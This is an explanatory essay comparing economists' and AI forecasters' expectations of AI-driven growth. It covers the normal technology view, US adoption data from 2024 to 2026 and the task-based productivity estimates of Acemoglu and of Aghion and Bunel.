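# What the public and experts expect AI to do to the economy, and the assumptions behind their forecasts

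## The three main views and the quantities they disagree about

Economists, AI companies, professional forecasters and pollsters disagree widely about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range at 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year over a decade. Hardly anyone would notice the difference at the low end, while at the high end the economy would double about every two and a half years.

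Most of the forecasts rest on one of three views. On the normal technology view, AI is a powerful general technology like electricity, and its effects will arrive over decades because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. On the transformative AI view, AI will replace human labour so widely that economic growth rises far above its historical rate. On the superintelligence view, AI will soon improve itself, surpass humans at nearly everything and change the world faster than earlier technologies could spread. People who hold these views disagree about how much the economy will grow, how fast AI will spread and when these changes will happen. They also often use the same words for different quantities, which makes the disagreement harder to follow.

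### Growth and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. A country that produced $100 billion of goods and services last year and $102 billion this year, at unchanged prices, grew by 2%. That is about the normal rate for the United States in recent decades. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The average since 1947 is higher, at 3.1%, according to the economist James Hamilton in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

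Growth in a single quarter is weak evidence for or against any of these views. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. (An annual rate is how much output would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued.) The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts a rate of 0.1% in early 2025 and 4% one quarter later. Hamilton, writing when the first estimate came out, attributed most of the improvement over the previous quarter to a buildup of unsold goods. AI investment was very large, but much of the money was spent on imports, so its net contribution to GDP was more modest.

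Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is the part of GDP growth that more workers and more machines do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that US private businesses outside farming produced 2.6% more in 2025 while using 1.7% more labour and capital, so their TFP rose by 0.8% after rounding. TFP in this sector grew 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025. A forecast for TFP is not a forecast for GDP, because GDP can grow without TFP growth. For example, building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, and later to the country's stock of capital, even if TFP never changes.

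Many forecasts cover only the growth that AI will add. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the bank Goldman Sachs at 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would mean 3.5% in total on a 2% baseline. Forecasts also differ in the period they cover and in whether they measure productivity or output. The economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 0.71% is a productivity gain spread over ten years, or about 0.07% a year, while the economist Anton Korinek's 18% is GDP growth in a single year. AI Frontiers compares the two figures directly and calls the difference 25-fold. With both expressed per year, the ratio is roughly 250, though it still compares productivity with output.

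### Why levels are easier to judge

Few people have a feel for the difference between 5% and 15% growth. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026). If the economy becomes *m* times as large over *T* years, yearly growth is *m*^(1/*T*) − 1. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year. Growing tenfold in 15 years requires 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its original size.

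| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

By this measure, 4.7% is already a dramatic forecast. The table also slightly understates how long doubling would take at the high rates, because growth would not jump to them overnight. If the economy grew 2% a year for the first five years, it would have to grow 6.1% a year for the next ten to double by year 15.

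The exercise also exposes vague claims. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who recommends "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s, which they interpret as growth of 100% a year. But the quote gives no time period for a doubling. One doubling every five years would mean growth of 14.9% a year, which is still extraordinary but much slower.

Some forecasts are stated as a level rather than a growth rate. Economists say a technology has a level effect when it makes a country permanently richer but growth then returns to its old rate, and a growth effect when the rate itself stays higher. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Wharton Budget Model in which AI raises GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. In the long run, AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth in this projection.

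At the other end, double-digit growth means 10% a year or more. "Explosive growth" has no settled threshold. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses the term for growth above 30% a year in world output, not US output alone.

### From capability to diffusion

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding the relevant precedents for a lawsuit, even if no one uses it for that. Adoption is the use of a technology by a person or a firm, as when a law firm starts using AI for its research. Diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy, until most law firms research cases this way and have rearranged their work around it.

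The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who set out the normal technology view, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, illustrates the steps: building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe four stages with examples from programming: the language model, then a product such as an AI code editor, then early adoption by individuals who make simple apps with it, and finally adaptation, such as extreme personalisation.

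Releasing a product to millions of people does not complete this process, because far fewer people may use it than have access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. The figure is from 2025 and describes one product, so it does not show how much people use AI now.

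A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, for example "artificial general intelligence by 2030". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary, and the forecast dates depend on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116, although the two descriptions sound nearly alike.

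Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists usually forecast when its effects will appear. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

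### The three views side by side

| View | Growth | Diffusion speed | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Near the historical rate or moderately above it | Slow: decades | No particular date for AGI; economic effects over decades |
| Transformative AI | Double digits, in some models 20–30% a year | Fast once AI can do the work | From 2027 to the 2040s, depending on the source |
| Superintelligence | Often no figure; 30% a year or more where authors give one | Faster than for any earlier technology | Late 2020s to early 2030s |

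*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) is the source of the figures in the middle row. It defines transformative AI as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans and could therefore automate all labour. It argues that once human labour no longer limits production, output could grow as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. The arrival dates it lists range from 2027, in two essays by people close to the AI industry, to 2047. The 2047 date comes from the same survey of researchers that put full automation of labour at 2116, so the list mixes forecasts of what AI will be able to do with forecasts of how the economy will use it.

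A person's date for AGI is often a poor guide to the growth they expect, so the views in the table don't fit on a single scale from cautious to bold. Moll and Imas call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI and think an explosion of capabilities is already under way, yet they consider 4–5% growth a more reasonable baseline than 10% for the next 10 to 15 years. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. They add that whether a new model disappoints or impresses should not affect whether people accept their view.

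Sarma and colleagues build this point into their own classification, which sorts expert opinion into three archetypes:

- Scaling maximalists think that today's methods, given more computing power and help from AI in research, will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.
- Paradigm shift advocates think that AGI needs new ideas as well. The nearer-term members of this camp expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical ones in the 2050s or later.
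- Economic sceptics may hold any of these dates, but they expect economic transformation only in the 2040s or later, because of regulation, the cost of reorganising firms, political resistance and the slowness of physical industries.

The review calls economic scepticism a "distinct dimension of disagreement rather than a point on the same spectrum." This fits the evidence from individual authors better than a single scale does. A list of three types partly obscures the distinction, because the first two date the arrival of AGI and the third dates a change in the economy, so one person can belong to the first and the third at once. Two axes, one for capability and one for diffusion, represent the disagreement better. Fast progress with slow diffusion would mean very capable systems in laboratories but ordinary economic growth. Modest improvements that firms adopt quickly could change the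 economy a good deal without AGI.

Some points on the map are less plausible than others, because how capable AI becomes may affect how quickly it spreads. People who expect superintelligence generally think very capable AI would speed up its own adoption by rewriting a firm's software, training its staff and handling its legal compliance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most important obstacles lie outside the technology. They also warn that a compromise between the two accounts may be contradictory, because each rests on its own theory of how technology changes society. Much of the disagreement among the three views is therefore about whether better AI removes the obstacles to its own use.

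### Experts and the lay public

Surveys on these questions call several kinds of people experts, and what each kind knows bears on a different part of the map.

Academic economists study how earlier technologies affected output, investment and wages, but they may not be up to date on what the newest AI systems do. Karger and colleagues found their economists through publications on AI or growth, conference programmes and the staff lists of leading economics departments. AI researchers, mostly computer scientists in universities and companies, know how people build and test the newest systems, but their job doesn't require them to know how hospitals or building firms adopt new tools.

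Company staff see unreleased models and are often the first to change how they work because of AI. They are among the AI insiders, people who work at or close to AI companies. Moll and Imas suspect that insiders extrapolate from their surroundings to the rest of the economy, and mention motivated reasoning as another possible cause of high forecasts. Policy researchers, at think tanks and similar institutions, follow the laws and political fights that can speed up or block diffusion. Although these two jobs are quite different, Karger and colleagues group company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts" in most of their results.

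Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy rather than their subject knowledge. Most of those in the survey by Karger and colleagues had finished in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. No group has a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI, and the superforecasters' record is mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. Sarma and colleagues caution that this skill may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events.

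In this literature, the lay public means survey respondents who were not chosen for their expertise. Some may still have relevant knowledge, such as a programmer or a bookkeeper who has watched AI change an office. A lay sample also may not be representative of the country. Karger and colleagues recruited theirs through CloudResearch Connect, an online platform whose members take part in studies for pay.

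## The case for slow diffusion: "AI as Normal Technology"

The normal technology view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. The word "normal", which they also apply to electricity and the internet, has caused much confusion. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They don't claim that AI's effects will be small or easy to foresee. They think their expectations for jobs are on the aggressive side compared with those of economists who study AI. The original essay gives no probabilities, leaves out military AI and makes no prediction about what will happen once AI is far more advanced than it is today.

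Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the main obstacles lie outside the technology applies to AI's economic effects but not to its misuse. They pointed out in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

Some critics object mainly to the label "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "AI as Normal Technology" seems to predict a gradual path to something very like AGI, and that "normal" is the wrong word for that. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Both points are fair, but neither bears on the prediction about timing.

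### Models, products and benchmarks

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better models sometimes make products much easier to build. Large language models have made it almost trivial to write a translation app, and the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving, which produced better data. But because a mistake on the road can kill someone, developers could expand their tests only gradually, and the process took more than two decades.

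"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's progress in many industries will look more like its progress in driving than in chess. Much of what an organisation knows has never been written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy also limit what firms will share with AI companies. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, may therefore have to go through its own trial and error.

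*Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of the essay, mentions that an AI that became extremely good at tasks such as coding might acquire general skills, and then advance in other fields without much feedback from them. Whether skills transfer this well is an empirical question. If they do, products will improve faster than the essay suggests, but firms will still have to adopt them.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that people overestimate AI's usefulness because they rely on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying memorised information, which language models do well. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but that work is harder to test because it takes judgment and has no single correct answer. Forecasts have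 the same problem. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

AI's technical ability does predict a good deal about where people use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared actual use at work with several "exposure scores", which rate occupations by how much AI could affect their tasks. The best score explained 53% of the variation in use between occupations but less than 9% of the variation between individual workers, so it poorly predicts whether a particular accountant uses AI.

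Evidence since 2025 has weakened the essay's claim that unreliability is a major barrier to useful agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues replied that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and that nobody had checked whether the agents copied existing software. But they accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck. They now argue for "open-world evaluations" of such tasks, with independent testers and published methods, because ordinary benchmarks can't cover them.

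### Safety-critical work

For an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will commit further crimes. Most of these systems use simple, decades-old statistical models. None use transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

"AI as Normal Technology" attributes much of this lag to safety, since complex models can fail in ways testers miss. Its main example is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly repeating diagnoses doctors had already made. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration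 often enforce caution in safety-critical fields, and the paper expects slow adoption to remain the norm there.

The list is good evidence about formal systems for judging people, but weaker evidence about chatbots, which professionals can use without waiting for an employer to buy anything. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this figure includes mundane uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

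More recent data support "AI as Normal Technology" on medicine but not on law. Bick and colleagues found that 4.9% of workers who prescribe treatments used generative AI for that task, while the task's exposure score predicted 25.5%. Among workers who research laws and precedents, 50.1% used it, compared with a predicted 27.8%. High stakes slow some uses, but not equally in every regulated profession.

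### Rebuilding organisations

In the essay's best-known historical argument, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station. Steam-age factories ran on large central engines, and early attempts to electrify them brought little advantage, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

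Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor left the factory much as it was. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole building around the production line. They also had to change how they supervised, hired and trained workers, who gained more autonomy. No one knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment. A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot but keeps its old staffing, review and billing is like a factory that replaced its engine but kept its old layout.

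One objection is that electrification required power stations, wiring and motors, while AI arrives as software on devices people already own. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet reached 20% about two years after it opened to commercial use, and personal computers were at 20% three years after the IBM PC went on sale.

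However, most of this lead came from use outside work. At work, 28% of employees used generative AI in its second year, close to the 25% who used a PC in its third year. Cheap software seems to have sped up AI adoption much more at home than at work.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say it is "quite possible" that AI adoption has been much slower than PC adoption, after accounting for hours of use and the high price of a PC. oliviahelens calls such comparisons somewhat twisted. The criticism is partly fair, because the essay gives no figure for hours of PC use. The essay shows that the case for record-speed adoption is weak, but not that AI adoption has been slower.

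In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They argue that it feels much faster because everyone has to decide whether to use each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide against it. People who got the internet in the 1990s, by contrast, had often spent years watching prices fall and trying it at work or at a friend's house.

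A stronger objection is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the reorganising itself. "AI as Normal Technology" answers that the hardest obstacles are legal and institutional. US air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are plain. The paper also notes that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made quick, while the bottlenecks remain. In legal services, it adds, competition is so intense that productivity gains can feed an arms race without benefiting society.

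This reply works well for problems that need a new law or an agreement among many parties, because faster software helps little with those. It works less well for integrating computer systems and teaching people to use them, which also cause some of the delay. The electricity example doesn't show how much time agents would save, because it doesn't separate the years spent rebuilding from the years spent working out what to build.

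Slow firms might also lose out to new ones. An accounting company built around AI from the start has no old habits to overcome, and it could take customers from established rivals before they finish reorganising. The closest evidence in the essay is again from new companies developing self-driving cars. Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and the more cautious Waymo became the leader in safety. Newcomers therefore face some of the same limits as incumbents, at least where mistakes are dangerous. The example is weak evidence about bookkeeping or advertising, where regulators don't revoke licences over bad drafts.

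"AI as Normal Technology" predicts gradual effects even if AI automates many tasks quickly. It argues that as a task becomes cheap to automate, its value falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. It concludes that if AGI means AI that can do every economically valuable task, the standard for AGI keeps changing, because automation changes which tasks are valuable. This argument depends on people finding new tasks faster than AI learns them, which people who expect transformative AI deny.

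### From hours of use to productivity

To show how little AI had affected work, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a calculation by Bick and colleagues based on the August 2024 survey. The formula is:

gain in labour productivity = share of work hours assisted by AI × productivity gain in those hours

The researchers had to estimate the share of hours from rough answers. Respondents said how many days they had used generative AI at work in the past week, and whether they used it for under 15 minutes, 15 to 60 minutes or more than an hour on those days. For someone who used it for 15 to 60 minutes on some workdays, the low estimate was 15 minutes on one day, and the high estimate was 59 minutes on every workday but one. In a five-day, 40-hour week, those estimates equal 0.6% and 9.8% of the person's hours. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the range was 0.5% to 3.5%.

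The second input was a productivity gain of 25%, roughly the median of five studies published in 2023 and 2024. Their results ranged from 14% for customer service agents to 56% for programmers on a single coding task. Multiplying the two inputs gives:

- Low estimate: 0.5% × 25% = 0.125%
- High estimate: 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

This is a one-off gain, not a yearly one, from using AI as much as people did in August 2024. The researchers called the calculation "extremely speculative". Later gains could be smaller, because workers probably start with the tasks where AI helps most, or larger, if models improve. If AI spread like PCs and the internet, and nothing else changed, the researchers expected the gain to double within a decade.

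Narayanan and Kapoor slightly misread the result. They write that 40% of adults used generative AI, but that this amounted to few work hours because most people used it infrequently. The 40% includes people who used AI only outside their jobs, and it wasn't used to calculate the hours of AI use at work. According to Bick and colleagues, that total was low mainly because 76% of workers reported no hours of use. This matters for forecasting because the total can rise quickly if non-users start using AI.

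The essay's inputs were eight months old when it came out. A revised version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, with data from late 2024, raised the share of work hours assisted by generative AI to between 1% and 5%. Respondents also reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours. If they used that time as productively as the rest of their day, output would rise by about 1.4%, well above the essay's upper figure. But the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* warns that such gains may not appear in productivity statistics immediately, and may become clearer once more firms formally build AI into their work.

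*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that AI use at work in the same survey rose from 28% in August 2024 to about 41% in November 2025. If hours per user and the 25% gain had stayed the same, the original range would have grown to roughly 0.2–1.3%. Both have probably changed, so this is a rough update, but the result is still far below double-digit growth.

### Adoption in 2026

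Surveys of firms give the lowest figures for AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed (2026), citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter, close to what firms had predicted six months before. In 2023, firms had expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

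The long-run trend is harder to judge because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), it asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function. Part of the rise from about 9% in mid-2025 must come from the broader wording. But adoption was already growing fast before the change, and Allen finds that the rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

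Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Surveys of workers give even higher figures, because many people use AI at work without a formal decision by their employer.

As of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, according to the polling company Gallup (2026). Only 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily. Six months earlier, these figures were 50%, 28% and 13%, according to Gallup's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026). The share of employees using AI daily therefore grew by almost a quarter in half a year, from a low base, while the share using it at least a few times a year grew by only 6%.

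Even people who use AI every workday may not use it for long. In the August 2024 survey, only 42% of them used it for an hour or more a day.

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In their surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six were above 70%. No task had a rate above 70%. Workers doing the same task differed greatly in how much they used AI, and most of the explainable variation came from some people using AI more than others across all their tasks.

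One reason may be that people have to learn how to use AI. Workers who had used it for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in comparable jobs, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. This could be because early adopters are keener, but two further tests also suggested that experience with AI in one area leads people to use it in others. This fits the slow learning that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It also gives some reason to expect faster growth later, because someone who has learned to use AI for one task can apply it to others with little extra effort.

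Few of these figures show whether firms have changed how they work. In February 2026, 41% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices, but that could mean anything from a new chatbot subscription to a redesigned department. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) finds that the benefits seem concentrated in individual tasks and are less visible in how workplaces run. As of May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had implemented AI said it had helped their productivity, though only 17% called the effect extremely positive.

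The views differ mainly about the last two rows of this table. The predictions follow from each side's arguments and have no agreed thresholds.

| Level of use | US evidence | Normal technology view | Transformative AI and superintelligence views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Chatbots run on ordinary phones and computers | Almost immediate | Almost immediate |
| Occasional use | 53% of employees, August 2026 | Can rise quickly | Rises quickly |
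| Intensive use | 16% of employees use AI daily, some of them only briefly | Rises over years as people learn | Rises steeply once AI can do most of a job |
| Changing how a firm works | 41% of employees report some integration, February 2026 | Takes decades | Takes years, because AI does much of the work or new firms replace old ones |

So far, the data fit the normal technology view fairly well. People took up AI quickly, but most still use it lightly, and productivity growth in 2025 was unremarkable. This is weak evidence against the other views, however, because their proponents also expect light use of less capable systems, with the steep rise coming only after AI can do most of a job by itself.

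A better test will come as AI passes that point. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular industries. They expect large effects to require such capabilities, but don't think the capabilities will always be enough. If agents could do most of the work in an industry and firms there still took many years to reorganise, that would be strong evidence for their view. Their view would be hard to defend if most firms instead reorganised within two or three years, or lost their customers to new companies organised around agents. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

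## Small gains from one formula: Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

Other economists have forecast the next decade using much the same kind of multiplication as Bick and colleagues. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in April 2024, Acemoglu (2025) concluded that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Two months after the draft appeared, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put other numbers into the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much.

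### Hulten's theorem

The formula rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that reviewing contracts accounts for 2% of a country's GDP, and AI makes the reviews 10% cheaper. The country can then do the same work with 0.2% fewer resources (2% × 10%), and can use what it saves to produce about 0.2% more. According to Hulten's theorem, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the sum of such savings over all tasks:

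TFP gain ≈ sum of (*s* × *c*) over all tasks

Here *s* is a task's share of GDP and *c* is the percentage fall in its cost. Put more simply, the gain is the share of the economy that AI affects times the average cost saving there. Both papers split each of these two parts in two:

TFP gain ≈ *E* × *P* × *C* × *L*

- *E* (exposure) is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or greatly speed up.
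- *P* (profitability) is the share of those tasks for which using AI will pay within ten years. AI may be able to sort a small firm's invoices, for example, but setting it up could cost more than it saves.
- *C* is the average saving in labour costs on the tasks where firms use AI.
- *L* is labour's share of the cost of those tasks. The rest pays for things such as buildings and equipment, so a 27% saving on wages lowers the total cost by less than 27%.

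### Two sets of inputs

With Acemoglu's inputs, AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy and lowers costs there by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. The 2024 draft's estimate was 0.71%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The draft also gave a lower estimate, under 0.55%, to allow for tasks that will be harder for AI to learn because they depend on context and have no objective measure of success.

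With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI affects 30% of the economy (0.60 × 0.50) and lowers costs there by 22.8% (0.40 × 0.57). Multiplying the two gives a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the inputs side by side and lets readers try their own. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

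| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's yearly result with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 0.20 points |
| Profitability | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 0.14 points |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.07 points |

Exposure explains 47% of the gap, profitability 33% and the cost saving 17%. These percentages are calculated with logarithms, which are the fair way to divide the gap when the inputs are multiplied together. Labour's share barely matters, and the papers didn't really disagree about it, because Aghion and Bunel kept the 57% from Acemoglu's draft.

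The two exposure figures measure different things. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of whether language models could significantly reduce the time each task takes. Another task-based study found 18.5% for advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from an International Monetary Fund paper that started from the abilities each job requires. The 60% is not a share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume the two shares would be similar as long as exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors.

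Such a broad measure makes a large cost saving harder to defend, because the workers studied become less typical as more of the economy counts as exposed. Aghion and Bunel's 40% is the average from three studies, of programmers (56%), analysts (40%) and customer service employees (25%), whose work suits language models unusually well. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Acemoglu similarly complains that the research in general concentrates on easy, well-defined tasks. His own 27% leaves out the programmers because their task was too narrow. It also matches the average of the analysts' 40% and the 14% that customer service employees gained in their first month, rather than the 25% they gained later.

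Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. The same study projected that about 50% of the tasks would be worth automating after ten years if costs fell 22% a year, which is how fast computing had been getting cheaper, and about 80% if they fell 50% a year. However, cheaper computing doesn't remove the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work, which Acemoglu thinks can use up much of the gain.

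Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 their median estimate, but it combines the highest cost saving they consider with an exposure figure near the top of their range. Using the midpoint of each input's range would give about 0.43. Their estimates run from 0.07 to 1.24, and the lowest agrees with Acemoglu's. Karger and colleagues summarise Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5–1.3, which seems to mix this calculation with a separate one based on history.

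In the historical calculation, Aghion and Bunel assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, or as computers and the internet did in the United States around 2000. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second. They also argue that the gains from electricity took about thirty years to arrive, and that machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, so the gains from AI are due about now. Counting thirty years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. The method shows how a large technological wave appears in the statistics, but it depends on the assumption that AI will be such a wave.

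### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. A new product has no share of GDP before someone invents it, so the formula gives it no weight. The omission is serious by Acemoglu's own account, since he told Lichtenberg that new tasks are the real way for AI to complement human workers. His example is the podcast, which greatly expanded the demand for news instead of making newspapers cheaper to produce.

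The formula also leaves out research. Aghion and Bunel say that AI could permanently raise the growth rate if it helps people produce ideas, though they note that a list of millions of possible new materials is little use until someone tests them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu dismisses this effect in a single sentence, even though more computing-heavy research could double productivity growth. That is a fair criticism of a paper about the macroeconomics of AI as a whole, but it doesn't affect the estimate of 0.07 for savings on existing work.

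One omission may make the estimates too high. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large companies already control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep innovative newcomers out. They think weak competition of this kind helps explain why growth slowed after the early 2000s despite the spread of smartphones and social networks.

Finally, Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, because it treats each task's share of spending as fixed. If AI made contract review almost free, firms would probably order more reviews but still spend less on them in total. Further savings on contract review would then add little to productivity, and a growing share of spending would go to work that AI can't do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares the approximation with an exact solution in a model where tasks complement one another.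 For a fairly large change, the approximation gives a TFP gain of 3.2% and the exact solution 2.9%. That error is small next to the tenfold gap between the two 2024 papers.

The formula always gives a one-time rise in the level of output. Suppose that AI could do every task in the economy and reduced all labour costs to zero. With Aghion and Bunel's labour share, the formula would give a gain of 57%. That is 4.6% a year if spread over ten years, with no further gain afterwards. The approximation would be useless in such an extreme case, but the example shows that the formula can't produce explosive growth whatever the inputs, so a low result isn't evidence that explosive growth is impossible.

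The yearly figures also depend on how quickly the gains are assumed to arrive. If Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% arrived in five years instead of ten, it would add about 1.3 points a year for those five years and nothing afterwards. They expect the boost to fade once the whole economy has adopted AI, as happened with computers. US labour productivity grew 1.4% a year between 1984 and 1995, sped up to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007, then slowed to 1.0% in the following decade.

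### Estimates with newer inputs

The 2024 inputs are now mostly of historical interest because they come from studies of models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, which mainly answered questions and drafted text. The studies did not cover agents that work for hours. But neither side has changed its numbers much. In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks. Aghion and Bunel repeat their 2024 estimates in *Ignore the doomsayers*.

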